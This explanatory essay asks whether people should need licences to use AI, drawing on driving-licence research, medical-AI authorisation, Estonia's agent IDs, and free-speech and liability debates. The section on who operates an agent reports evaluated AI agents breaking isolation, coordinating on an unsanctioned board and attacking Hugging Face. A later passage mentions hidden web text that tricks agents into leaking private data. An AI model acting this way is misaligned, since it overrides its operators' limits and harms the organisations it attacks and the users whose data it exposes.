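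Some of these cars will still need a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take the controls. While the car drives itself, the police can't prosecute that person for speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge must still be qualified and fit to drive, because the car may ask them to take over, and responsibility returns to them if they don't respond in time. Other cars, such as robot taxis, will carry only passengers, who need no licence. A licensed company must oversee those journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. It must show that it is reputable, financially sound and able to do the job.

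In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well its division of duties works. That division is clearer than anything that exists for AI agents, partly because driving is a single, well-defined task. The Highway Code already sets out how a driver should behave at a junction, but no such code covers an agent told to "sort out my finances".

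### Licensing the AI system itself

Medicine has narrower tasks, and a British commission recently proposed authorising new medical AI models in stages, which it compares to the "L-plates" that learner drivers display on their cars. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up the commission in 2025 and summarises its recommendations in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). A model would first be used under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe with real patients. The regulator would keep monitoring it afterwards and would have stronger powers to act if it fell short.

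Graduated licensing for new drivers rests on the same principle, but under this scheme a hospital has to supply the supervision. According to HTN, a health technology news service, healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI would be suitable places for the first stage. The scheme would therefore test the organisation that uses the model as well as the model. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a research charity that worked with the commission, said the "real test" would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. The commission only advises, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate response from across government.

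Continuous monitoring suits AI better than a single exam, because a model's performance can change after approval. The head of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in British hospitals, reports that performance sometimes changes in routine use. But monitoring depends on knowing the right answer. A hospital can compare a model's reading of a scan with the later diagnosis, whereas nobody checks most of the advice that chatbots give people at home.

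A driver who might lose a licence has a reason to be careful, but an AI system has no career or savings to protect. A British legal taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. A "licence" for a medical model is therefore a form of product approval, and its duties fall on a company or a hospital.

Estonia plans to give AI agents an identity, which is different from a licence. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal for "AI ID codes", announced in the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). People often have to give an AI assistant full access to their accounts if they want it to handle their affairs. An ID code would let them limit the agent to viewing data, preparing certain documents, making payments up to a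 set amount or working at certain hours. The News International's *How Estonia plans to control AI agents through digital identities* (2026) gives the example of a business whose agent pays only invoices below a set amount. The codes would also make every action traceable to a responsible human.

Under this plan, neither the agent nor its owner has to pass a test. It resembles a company payment card with a spending limit, which protects the firm even if the employee is careless. That makes it attractive for home users, who have no employer to train them. However, DigiconAsia (2026) lists enforcement, liability and timing as unresolved. The limits also work only where a bank or government office checks the code, so they don't stop an agent that breaks into a computer without identifying itself.

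### Who operates an agent?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had both made the agents and run them, so licensing customers could not have prevented the attack.

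A driver or pilot is clearly an operator, but the user of an AI agent may only choose a goal and decide which accounts and tools the agent can reach. The agent then chooses the steps, and the company that hosts it may be the only one able to watch thousands of agents at once and stop them. The work of a single driver is therefore split between the user and the company, and no person or organisation does the part left to the agent.

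Britain's approach to self-driving cars suggests how to divide responsibility for AI agents. The developer could be responsible if an agent breaks into a computer when its user didn't ask it to, and the user could be responsible for the goal and the access he gave it. A business that runs agents for its customers would have a duty to supervise them, like the licensed company behind a robot taxi. A test for individual users would then be much shorter than a driving test. It might cover how to set limits on an agent, what never to delegate and how to stop it.

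A licence that applied only to the release of new models might not have covered the Hugging Face agents, because OpenAI was still testing them. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this gap in 2023, when they suggested licensing development as well.

### Uses that no maker foresees

People who want to train users reply that the makers of a general tool can't foresee everything it will do. Car designers in 1966 had a simpler problem. Drivers crash for many reasons but hit the steering column in much the same way, so one design can protect them in crashes the designer never imagined. The same AI model may draft letters in one office and calculate drug doses in another, where an error that would be a nuisance in a letter can kill someone. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can predict the uses of frontier models, and developers can't predict them much better, since their models sometimes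 have abilities they didn't expect.

Some hazards recur across uses, and makers are the right people to fix them. One is hidden text on a web page that tricks an agent into revealing its user's private information. A developer can train its agents to ignore such instructions, or to ask before they send anything sensitive, and every user benefits whatever the task. But the developer can't know that a user's mother has weak kidneys, or that a warehouse's stock list is a month out of date. If the user doesn't supply the missing fact or notice that the answer ignores it, better engineering may not help. A maker held responsible for every such case would have a reason to refuse to answer questions on whole subjects, even from people who could use the answers safely.

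Makers can correct an AI model they host faster than they can correct the cars already on the road. In 2012 every new American car had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, but Kahane found that only about a fifth of the cars on the road had it. Safer cars take many years to replace older ones. A company that hosts a model can change it for all its users in a day, including to address uses it learned about only that week. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those copies keep their faults, as old cars do, and their users can also remove the safeguards.

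## The case for open access, with liability for harm

Supporters of open access accept that people will run such copies, and would let anyone use any AI model without a test or a background check. They would rely on the law that already covers other tools, under which criminals face prosecution and careless people have to pay for the damage they do. They object that licensing would restrict reading and speech, concentrate power, fail to stop criminals and let people with their own interests control the exam. Some of these objections apply much more strongly to one kind of licence than to another.

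### Books, computers and free speech

Supporters of open access compare a chatbot to a book or a computer rather than a car, because it mostly produces text for its user to read, while a driver who looks away can kill a pedestrian. People can read a chemistry textbook without passing an exam, even though it can help a poisoner. Under a universal licence, people would need official permission to ask a chatbot about a war, a symptom or the wording of a petition.

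In the United States this argument rests on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld a right to receive information as well as a right to speak. In 1945 the Court struck down a Texas law that required a licence to recruit workers for a union, partly because it infringed the workers' right to hear the recruiter. In 1965 it ruled that the Post Office could not make people return a postcard requesting communist propaganda from abroad before delivering it to them.

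Barthold mainly attacks rules on what chatbots may say, but the postcard ruling is more directly relevant to a licence for users. The AI driver's licence would require a course and exam lasting at least five hours, a far bigger obstacle than a postcard.

American courts haven't settled whether chatbot output counts as speech. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first judge to face the question, in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was "not prepared" to say that it does at that early stage, and that the case later settled. The same judge let the chatbot company rely on its users' right to receive speech, as a commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, notes. That right gives opponents of a user licence a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can speak.

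A Supreme Court ruling of March 2026 may also limit what an exam could cover. The Court sided with a Colorado therapist who had challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity, for minors. It rejected the idea that professionals' speech deserves less protection because the state licenses them. According to FindLaw's summary, it also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications and haven't dictated a professional's point of view. An exam on how models make mistakes looks like a test of qualifications, but one in ethical reasoning, which would be part of Walther's syllabus, could look like a test of opinions.

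Supporters of licensing can reply that people use models to take actions as well as to get ideas, as when an agent pays invoices or breaks into a hospital's computers. Governments also already test people who use one means of speech. American radio amateurs must pass an exam to transmit, but the exam covers equipment and interference, and anyone may listen without a licence.

Computer code is harder to classify because the code an attacker wants is also text. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and applied the rule to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this violated his freedom of speech. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again. The speech argument is therefore strong against requiring a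 licence for every chatbot user, but much less certain against vetting people who want to use hacking tools.

### The right to compute

Some American legislators are protecting access by statute rather than waiting for the courts. Montana was the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, which its governor signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's freedom to own and use computing tools, including AI, for lawful purposes. If a state or local restriction infringes the rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The Act expressly counts any "test" or "permit" as a restriction, so a Montana city that wanted chatbot users to take an exam would have to show that nothing milder would work.

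The Act doesn't override federal law, so Congress could still require a licence in Montana. It doesn't bind private companies either, so OpenAI and Anthropic can keep vetting Montanans who want their hacking tools. The Act lists fraud and harmful deepfakes as examples of compelling interests, but the list is open-ended, so a court might also accept a narrow test meant to prevent cyberattacks.

Similar bills have made slow progress elsewhere. New Hampshire's House passed one in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and it did not become law. An Ohio bill left its House committee with amendments on 10 June, the last action listed on FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). A measure in Idaho failed. Most of the bills pending this spring followed a model from ALEC, a conservative group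 that drafts legislation for the states, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026). LSSC campaigns against state laws that restrict local governments.

Supporters disagree about how much these laws add. Barthold thinks the Constitution already protects AI output, whereas the essay *The Right to Compute* predicts that courts in the other 49 states would probably presume that a law on who may use AI was valid. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, want the right written down so that officials can't gradually make ordinary computing require a "permission slip". They stress that the right wouldn't excuse crime or negligence, just as following Google Maps doesn't excuse a driver who breaks a traffic law. But that driver also needs a driving licence, so the example doesn't show that penalties alone are enough.

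### Who would hold the power

Licensing could also put the most powerful models in too few hands. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a provider of free AI courses, made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for developers.

Howard begins by claiming that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse. A pen-maker, for example, can't stop someone from writing a blackmail letter. A regulator who insisted on safe models would therefore leave the public with a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while a few companies kept the full model. Those companies could study it, modify it and use it to build a better one, so they would pull further ahead. Rivals, governments and criminals would then try to get a model of their own through training, theft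 or bribery. Howard fears that the groups that succeeded could become more powerful than any state, and thinks that such gaps in power have historically led to violence and subservience.

Only part of Howard's argument applies to user licences, because they wouldn't stop anyone from building a model. If almost everybody could pass a cheap exam, the distribution of power would stay roughly the same. Trusted access comes closer to what Howard feared, because two companies, sometimes together with US officials, decide which security teams get the strongest tools. Any licence that only a hosted service can check would also give governments a reason to discourage open-weight models, which Howard considers the main safeguard against concentrated power.

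Howard's remedy is to give everyone the full models, because he thinks most people aren't "Bad Guys" and would use them to create and protect. But defenders can outnumber attackers and still lose, since an attacker needs only one hospital with one unrepaired flaw. Howard also wrote that "We have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Waiting is harder to defend now that an OpenAI model has met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

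Howard would regulate the use of models but not their development, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The distinction between use and development is blurrier than it seems, because a developer can do harm with a model before it has any customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Would criminals take the test?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would fail to achieve its own aims because malicious developers would ignore it. To catch them, governments would have to monitor the data centres where companies train models, and to extend that monitoring as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44.

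Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that training Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, cost under $1 million. Training took 384 processors 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. A great many companies could afford even the higher figure. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

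The essay argues against licences for developers, and not all of its points apply to users. The claim that criminals would ignore the rule is stronger for users, because they can avoid a licence by downloading a model, whereas a developer needs a data centre. Policing those users would mean inspecting personal computers, which is more intrusive than monitoring a few hundred industrial sites. The point about falling costs applies indirectly. Once many groups can afford to train a model with a given ability, one of them will probably release it openly, and requiring a licence to use that ability on a hosted service will then protect very little.

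Kapoor and Narayanan also warn of "monoculture", in which thousands of apps depend on one model and share its security flaws, or every employer uses the same software and rejects the same applicant. Monoculture results from having few developers, and licensing users would reduce the number of developers only if the cost of checking licences drove small providers out of business.

A rule can still be useful when some people break it. Some people drive without a licence, but most who want to drive take the test. A competence test for AI is meant for careless users, and most of them would comply too. A delay of a year or two is also useful if defenders use it to repair their systems, as Ee and colleagues hope. The futility argument also weakens the case for liability, because a criminal who can hide from a licence inspector can usually hide from someone who wants to sue him.

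### Who would write the exam

The critic who expected pressure groups to fill the AI driver's licence with arbitrary rules worried that it would test obedience instead of skill. Zhang (2024) makes a related complaint about licences for companies in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*. The paper argues that if chatbot providers had to prove their fairness and accuracy before opening, few newcomers could enter the market and existing firms would face less competition.

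If users need a licence, existing professions may be the bigger worry. Barthold finds that most American proposals so far would either stop people from using chatbots for expert advice or keep minors away from chatbots that are too friendly. Lawyers and doctors sell advice that a chatbot gives away. Their associations would therefore have a financial reason to support a demanding exam for any layperson who wants to ask a model about a will or a rash, even if they sincerely believed the exam was for safety. Friedman complained that trades keep out rival practitioners, and a user licence could also let them keep their own customers from getting advice elsewhere.

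Governments could misuse an exam too. One on "misinformation" could require candidates to give the official answer to a disputed question.

Regulators can reduce these risks by publishing the questions, as the amateur radio examiners do, so that anyone can check what the exam tests. They could also limit an AI exam to facts about how models fail. The problem would remain without a public licence, because AI companies would still choose who gets the strongest tools.

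### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Liability burdens only people who have done harm, which makes it easier to reconcile with free speech than licensing is. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts can protect chatbot output and still punish content that the First Amendment doesn't cover. In the Colorado case, the Supreme Court noted that malpractice claims require strict proof of injury, which leaves "breathing room" for speech.

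Most supporters of open access want users to bear most of the liability. Howard would hold toolmakers responsible only if they were negligent or directly contributed to the harm. MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* warns that if developers faced broad liability for bad advice, they would stop their models from discussing the riskiest subjects, and users would lose some of the information they value most. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1959 that if a Los Angeles bookseller had to answer for the content of every book in his shop, he would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read.

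A court also has to decide how careful a user should have been. Zhang recommends a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a lawyer could remove a 5% risk of a $20,000 loss by spending an hour, worth $300, checking the cases in a brief. The check would prevent $1,000 of harm on average, so skipping it is negligent.

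If the lawyer expects to pay for the whole loss, he has a reason to make the check without any official telling him to. The economist Steven Shavell examined when this works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs, a group that includes licences, and identified four conditions that decide between them:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when the people who create a risk understand it, and the cost of reducing it, better than officials do.
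- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters less when the harm could exceed everything the injurer owns. If the lawyer has only $2,000 to lose, his expected payment is $100, and the $300 check no longer pays.
- **Escape from suit.** Liability also deters less when victims may not sue, perhaps because they can't tell who hurt them. If they sue one time in ten, the lawyer's expected payment is again $100.
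- **Running costs.** Courts cost money mainly when something has gone wrong, whereas officials have to inspect or examine everyone, including people who would never have done any harm.

Shavell thought that knowledge and running costs generally favoured liability, and that the other two conditions favoured rules set in advance. He expected most serious risks to need some of both.

### A lawyer and a mass killer

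In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers in many countries have since made the same mistake. Like damages, a fine for misleading a court makes lawyers pay after they misuse the tool, and a client who loses a case because of such a brief can also sue for malpractice.

All four of Shavell's conditions favour liability here. The lawyer knows which cases his argument depends on and can look each one up in minutes, while an official would know nothing about the brief. The loss is usually wasted fees or, at worst, the value of the client's claim, and the lawyer or his insurer can often pay it. He is unlikely to escape liability, because his name is on the document and the other side has a strong reason to check it. Punishing the lawyers who file invented cases also costs less than examining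 more than a million American lawyers on a subject that changes every few months.

Suppose somebody uses a model to help make and release a dangerous virus, and a thousand people die. He may understand his plan better than any official does, but he wants the harm that liability is supposed to make him avoid. If a court valued each life at $10 million, he would owe $10 billion, and insurers don't normally cover deliberate killing. He may be abroad, unidentified or dead. Prison can deter some people who can't pay damages, but not someone who expects to die in the attack. Court costs are small compared with a loss of this size, which would justify spending a great deal to prevent the attack.

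Liability therefore suits the lawyer far better than the killer. But even in the lawyer's case, which is the best example of liability at work, it depends partly on the licence he already holds to practise law. The bar keeps his name on a register, many firms carry insurance, and he can lose his career as well as his money. Someone who represents himself in court and files the same invented cases has less to lose and is less likely to know that he should check them.

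Many ordinary accidents would also never lead to a lawsuit. A landlord whose model wrongly rejects an applicant can afford to compensate her, but she will probably never find out why she didn't get the flat. A mother is unlikely to sue her son for giving her the wrong dose of medicine. In cases like these, the threat of a lawsuit gives the user little reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance can help when whoever caused the harm couldn't otherwise pay. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 required drivers to insure against injuries to other people, five years before the driving test became compulsory. A government could require the same of businesses that run AI agents. Insurers might then charge more for untrained staff, or refuse to cover them, and so create a private competence test. But insurance pays only the victims who come forward, and it wouldn't deter a deliberate attacker.

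Howard considers liability enough for the misuse of ordinary technology, but to prevent catastrophes from extremely powerful AI he would also secure the places where an attack could do its damage, such as chemical laboratories. If criminals could use benchtop DNA printers to make a pathogen, he would protect every printer, which he thinks would be a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. This would obstruct an attacker whichever AI model he had used. The approach is more practical for DNA printers, which are specialised machines, than for software, because a cyberattack can start from any computer and hit any other whose owner hasn't patched it.

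## Do licensing tests make operators safer?

Competence tests are meant to prevent injuries. No government has yet required one for AI users, so the best evidence on whether they work comes from driving, which researchers have studied for about half a century. They have found little evidence that courses prevent crashes, somewhat better evidence for one kind of exam, and the strongest evidence for rules that limit what beginners may do.

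### Skill, exposure and selection

A licensing scheme can reduce crashes in three ways. It can improve drivers' skill, so that each mile is safer. It can reduce their exposure, so that they drive fewer miles. It can also change who drives, which researchers call selection, by rejecting the worst candidates or deterring them from applying.

Suppose a country adopts a new licensing scheme for 17-year-olds, and their crashes fall by 15%. If they also drive 12% less, their crashes per mile fall by only about 3% (0.85 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.97). Pedestrians are still better off because there are fewer crashes, but most of the reduction comes from the teenagers driving less, and they have hardly become better drivers.

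Selection can also mislead researchers. If cautious teenagers sign up for an optional course and reckless ones don't, the graduates will have fewer crashes even if they learned nothing. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who is offered the course, so the groups are similar at the start.

### The DeKalb County experiment

The best-known trial of driver training took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, from December 1977 to June 1981. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted to know whether the best course educators could design would reduce crashes. According to *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (de Winter and Kovácsová, 2016), more than 16,000 secondary school pupils took part, all of whom wanted a licence as soon as possible. Researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, matched for sex, family background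 and school grades.

The project offered one group a full course of about 70 hours, with classroom lessons, filmed simulations, and practice on a driving range and real roads. It offered another group a 20-hour course that taught only what pupils needed to pass the driving test and left out hazard perception, alcohol and skids. The control group received no lessons from the project, so those pupils presumably learned from parents, friends or commercial schools.

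| | Full course | Short course | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on a 56-question knowledge test | 48.2 | 44.4 | No figure |
| Correct actions on a 30-minute road test, taken after licensing | 68.8% | 64.8% | 62.1% |
| Share licensed within six months of finishing the course or turning 16 | 70.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| Crashes per driver in the first six months, among licensed drivers who had finished any course they were assigned | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.122 |
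| Miles driven the previous day, among licensed drivers who drove | 21.1 | 22.8 | 24.9 |

Pupils on the full course knew more than pupils on the short course, and they drove better than both other groups when an examiner was watching. But about a year after the project ended, neither course had made a statistically significant difference to the number of crashes or traffic offences per pupil assigned to it.

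Drivers who finished the full course and got a licence had about 16% fewer crashes in their first six months than licensed drivers in the control group, but the lessons may not have been the reason. About 65% of the drivers who finished the full course had high grades, compared with 60% of the control group, probably because weaker pupils were more likely to drop out. In a telephone survey, licensed drivers from the full-course group also reported driving about 16% fewer miles the previous day than those in the control group. On these figures, the two groups had almost the same number of crashes per mile, though this is a rough check because the survey covered only about 500 drivers in each group and a single day. The short course was followed by just as large a reduction in crashes, although it taught nothing about alcohol or how to spot hazards.

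Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reanalysed the data in 1986. After they adjusted for grades, sex and family background, pupils assigned to the full course were 16% more likely than the control group to get a licence and 11% more likely to have crashed. The course had helped teenagers start driving sooner, which exposed them to a greater risk of crashing.

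In *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, Peck (1996) reviewed these analyses and concluded that the training brought no safety benefit and increased teenage accidents by promoting earlier licensing. Peck emphasised that the answer depends on the unit of analysis. In a later paper, he found a small reduction in crashes per licensed driver, which lasted up to 18 months. Parents whose daughter will drive anyway may reasonably care about the risk per driver, but a government deciding whether to pay for the course should count crashes per pupil, because the course also affects how many pupils drive.

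### Other trials of driver education

*School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) is a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews the evidence on health measures. It found three randomised trials with 17,965 participants, 16,338 of them from DeKalb. In a New Zealand trial, boys who took a course got their licences after an average of 111 days, compared with 300 days for boys who didn't. For girls the averages were 105 and 415 days. In an Australian trial, 42% of each group had at least one crash after getting their licences. In the other two trials, slightly more of the trained pupils crashed, though chance could explain the difference.

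Roberts and Kwan did not count better driving skills as a success, because they couldn't be sure that better skills led to fewer crashes. They recommended that nobody offer driver education outside a randomised trial. All three trials date from the early 1980s, and a modern course could be better. Its supporters would still need to show that it prevents crashes, not just that its graduates score well.

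Education after licensing has done no better. Cochrane's *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes* covers 24 trials, mostly of remedial courses for Americans with poor driving records. In the 15 remedial trials that reported crashes, trained drivers had 2% fewer crashes than the others, which could be due to chance. Many of the trials were poorly run, and researchers seem to have been less likely to publish unfavourable results. The trials included close to 300,000 people for some outcomes, enough for the reviewers to rule out even a modest benefit.

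Britain has since tried newer methods in a trial that recruited more than 28,000 people aged 17 to 24 (Helman and Weekley, 2024, *Driver2020*). The trial offered learners a logbook app, online training in spotting hazards or a one-day class. It offered people who had just passed their test either an app that scored their driving or a plan for agreeing limits with a parent or other mentor. None of the five reduced the number of collisions that participants reported in their first year. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and only about 10,000 people completed all the surveys.

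Only 3% to 16% of participants took up each of the five measures, even though all of them had volunteered for a road safety study. If one person in ten takes a course that cuts their own crashes by 20%, crashes in the whole group fall by only 2%, too small a drop for a trial of this size to detect. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the courses affect people who complete them. The low uptake does support the argument that AI training should be compulsory because a voluntary course would miss most of the people it is meant for.

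Duane Shell and Ian Newman, researchers in Nebraska, are more positive about driver education. They followed more than 150,000 young people who got their provisional permits between 2003 and 2010, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln (2016). They say that driver education significantly improves safety between 16 and 18, and that the benefit lasts at least into the mid-twenties. But the young people weren't assigned at random. They could take a course or submit a log of 50 hours of supervised practice, and families who chose the course may have differed in ways that also affect crashes. Fifty hours of practice is also substantial, so the study compares two kinds of preparation.

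Courses probably disappoint partly because many crashes result from choices. A driver who speeds to impress his friends usually knows the limit and how to brake. De Winter and Kovácsová report that drivers become more skilful with practice, but that risky attitudes are hard to change and that deliberate offences such as drink-driving increase with years of driving. Some training can also make people overconfident. *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024), a companion report on the learners in the British trial, cites skid courses that seem to have encouraged young drivers to take more risks.

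### What the test adds to the course

None of these trials compared people who had to pass a driving test with people who didn't. The control group in DeKalb still had to pass Georgia's test before driving legally. The trials therefore show that a course adds little when a test is already required, but they don't measure the effect of the test itself. No government seems to have randomly exempted some new drivers from the test, so researchers have mostly had to study what happened when a test changed.

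Britain made such a change in 2002, when it added a hazard perception test to its theory exam. Candidates watch films of traffic and respond when they see a danger developing. Researchers at the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) had argued for the test because several studies had linked poor hazard perception to a higher risk of accidents, and because learners could improve with training. The evidence for the link was not conclusive. In an early trial described in *Hazard perception testing*, drivers' scores were related to their accident records, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

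The main evidence on the hazard test's effect comes from *Cohort II* (2008), by Wells, Tong and colleagues, who surveyed successive groups of British learners and new drivers from 2001. Some had qualified before the test began and others afterwards. The study counted crashes on public roads for which the driver accepted some blame, excluding low-speed ones. After adjustment for age, experience and mileage, new drivers who had taken the test reported about 11% fewer of these crashes in their first year. Because the study allowed for mileage, the difference is more likely to reflect skill than less driving. However, the drivers reported their own crashes, and other things besides the test may have changed between the groups.

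The hazard test may work partly because people have to prepare for it. In the *Driver2020* trial, more learners took up the hazard training than the logbook or the class, and people told interviewers they valued measures that would help them pass their theory test. Those who did the training needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass it, compared with 1.37 for similar learners in the control group. A compulsory exam can get people to practise a skill they would otherwise ignore, but that helps only if the skill matters on the road.

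Changes to the practical test have a weaker record. In 2017 Britain added satnav directions to the test and made candidates drive independently for longer. An earlier trial of the new version found no significant reduction in collision risk, according to a summary on a government register of *Transforming the Practical Driving Test Final Report* by DVSA, the agency that runs the test. The new version may still test useful skills. Candidates in both groups had to pass a practical test, so again the trial can't show what would happen without one.

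A test can also make roads safer by keeping the worst drivers off them, but only if it identifies them reliably. In a British study from the late 1990s, learners took the road test twice, with different examiners. De Winter and Kovácsová call the agreement between the two results surprisingly low, and recommend longer tests, standard routes and checklists. Retakes also let more poor drivers through. A poor driver with a 40% chance of passing each attempt has a 78% chance of passing within three, even if he learns nothing between them.

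Examiners also see candidates on their best behaviour. A TRL study of 809 British learners suggested that some drivers have adequate skill but a high accident risk because of their motivation. It raised the possibility that examiners could spot such drivers from how they drove on the test, but its conclusions were explicitly tentative.

### Licences for people who could not drive

*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in New Delhi, where people could get a driving licence without passing a real test. The experiment followed 822 people who applied in 2004 and 2005. Recruiters approached only men because all the women in a pilot study had dropped out.

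The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. They offered one group a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a month's pay, for getting a licence within 31 days of getting a learner's licence, one day more than the legal minimum wait. They offered another group up to 15 free driving lessons, and the comparison group applied as usual. Applicants who got a licence then took a surprise test run by an independent driving school. The examiner first asked basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, and refused to take anyone on the road who couldn't answer them.

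Among those who had obtained licences, 69% of the bonus group and 61% of the comparison group failed at this stage, compared with only 11% of the group offered lessons. The lessons clearly taught people to handle a car but did much less to help them get a licence. People offered lessons were far less likely to get one than people offered the bonus. In the 2006 paper, they were at best slightly more likely to get one than ordinary applicants, although the version published in 2007, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, describes them as more likely.

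Most applicants who succeeded had hired an agent, a private go-between who dealt with the licensing office. Only 12% of those who used an agent took the official driving test, compared with nearly all of those who didn't. The test was also a poor guide to skill, since good drivers failed it about as often as bad ones. About 35% of people who started out by taking it failed. Bertrand and colleagues suspected that officials failed applicants arbitrarily so that they would pay an agent, who would share the money with the officials.

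Bertrand and colleagues sent actors to ask agents for help, to find out which rules the agents could get round. Agents offered a licence to actors who said they had no time to learn to drive, and charged them no more than anyone else. But they often turned away actors who had no proof of age or address. The researchers suggested that a supervisor can later check whether an applicant's documents were in order, but not whether he could drive when he got his licence.

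The experiment measured how well people handled a car, not how often they crashed. Some of those who failed may have learned before they drove alone. The surprise test also covered only about half of the applicants, mainly because many of the others never got a licence. Even so, the experiment shows that a country can require a driving test by law while most new licence holders can't drive. This problem would not show up in statistics that compare countries with and without a test.

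### Graduated licensing

Graduated licensing puts less weight on the exam. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) describes the American version, which has three stages for people under 18. They first drive only under supervision, then alone but with limits on driving at night and carrying several young passengers, and finally with a full licence.

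These limits target the situations in which beginners are most likely to crash. For drivers under 25, carrying one passenger raises the risk of a fatal crash by 24% to 89%, and two or more raise it by 70% to 192%. Learners rarely crash while an experienced driver sits beside them, but the risk jumps when they start to drive alone. According to the studies that Weekley and colleagues cite, most of the improvement that comes with experience happens in the first 1,000 to 3,000 miles of solo driving. Graduated licensing lets beginners drive those miles in safer conditions.

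Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* covers 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Crashes fell in every place studied. In the five studies that gave comparable figures for 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by 8% to 27% in the first year, with a median of 15.5%. Most of the studies compared crashes before and after a law, or places with and without one, so something else might explain part of the change. The schemes also differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results or tell which restrictions worked best.

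Stricter laws seem to work better. McCartt, Teoh, Fields and colleagues (2010), in *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, compared American states from 1996 to 2007. They used drivers aged 30 to 59 as a comparison group to allow for other influences on crashes, such as better roads. Compared with laws the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated "poor", laws it rated "good" were associated with a 30% lower fatal crash rate among drivers aged 15 to 17, and laws it rated "fair" with an 11% lower rate. Estimates vary with the method, though. *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011), from the US National Institutes of Health, reports reductions of 8% to 14% among 16- and 17-year-olds.

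Rates per head or per licensed driver can't distinguish safer driving from less driving. Graduated licensing is designed to reduce exposure to risk by making teenagers wait longer for a licence and keeping new drivers off the road at some of the most dangerous times. Much of the reduction therefore probably comes from limits on when, and with whom, they drive. Australian evidence suggests that at least 120 hours of supervised driving probably improves safety too, but Weekley and colleagues consider this less well established than the benefit of starting to drive later.

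Masten and colleagues studied fatal crashes in all 50 states between 1986 and 2007 and found that the benefit of graduated licensing may not last. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, graduated licensing was associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds, to whom the restrictions no longer applied. Because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes than 16-year-olds, a smaller percentage rise can cancel much of the gain. The researchers found no significant change for ages 16 to 19 combined.

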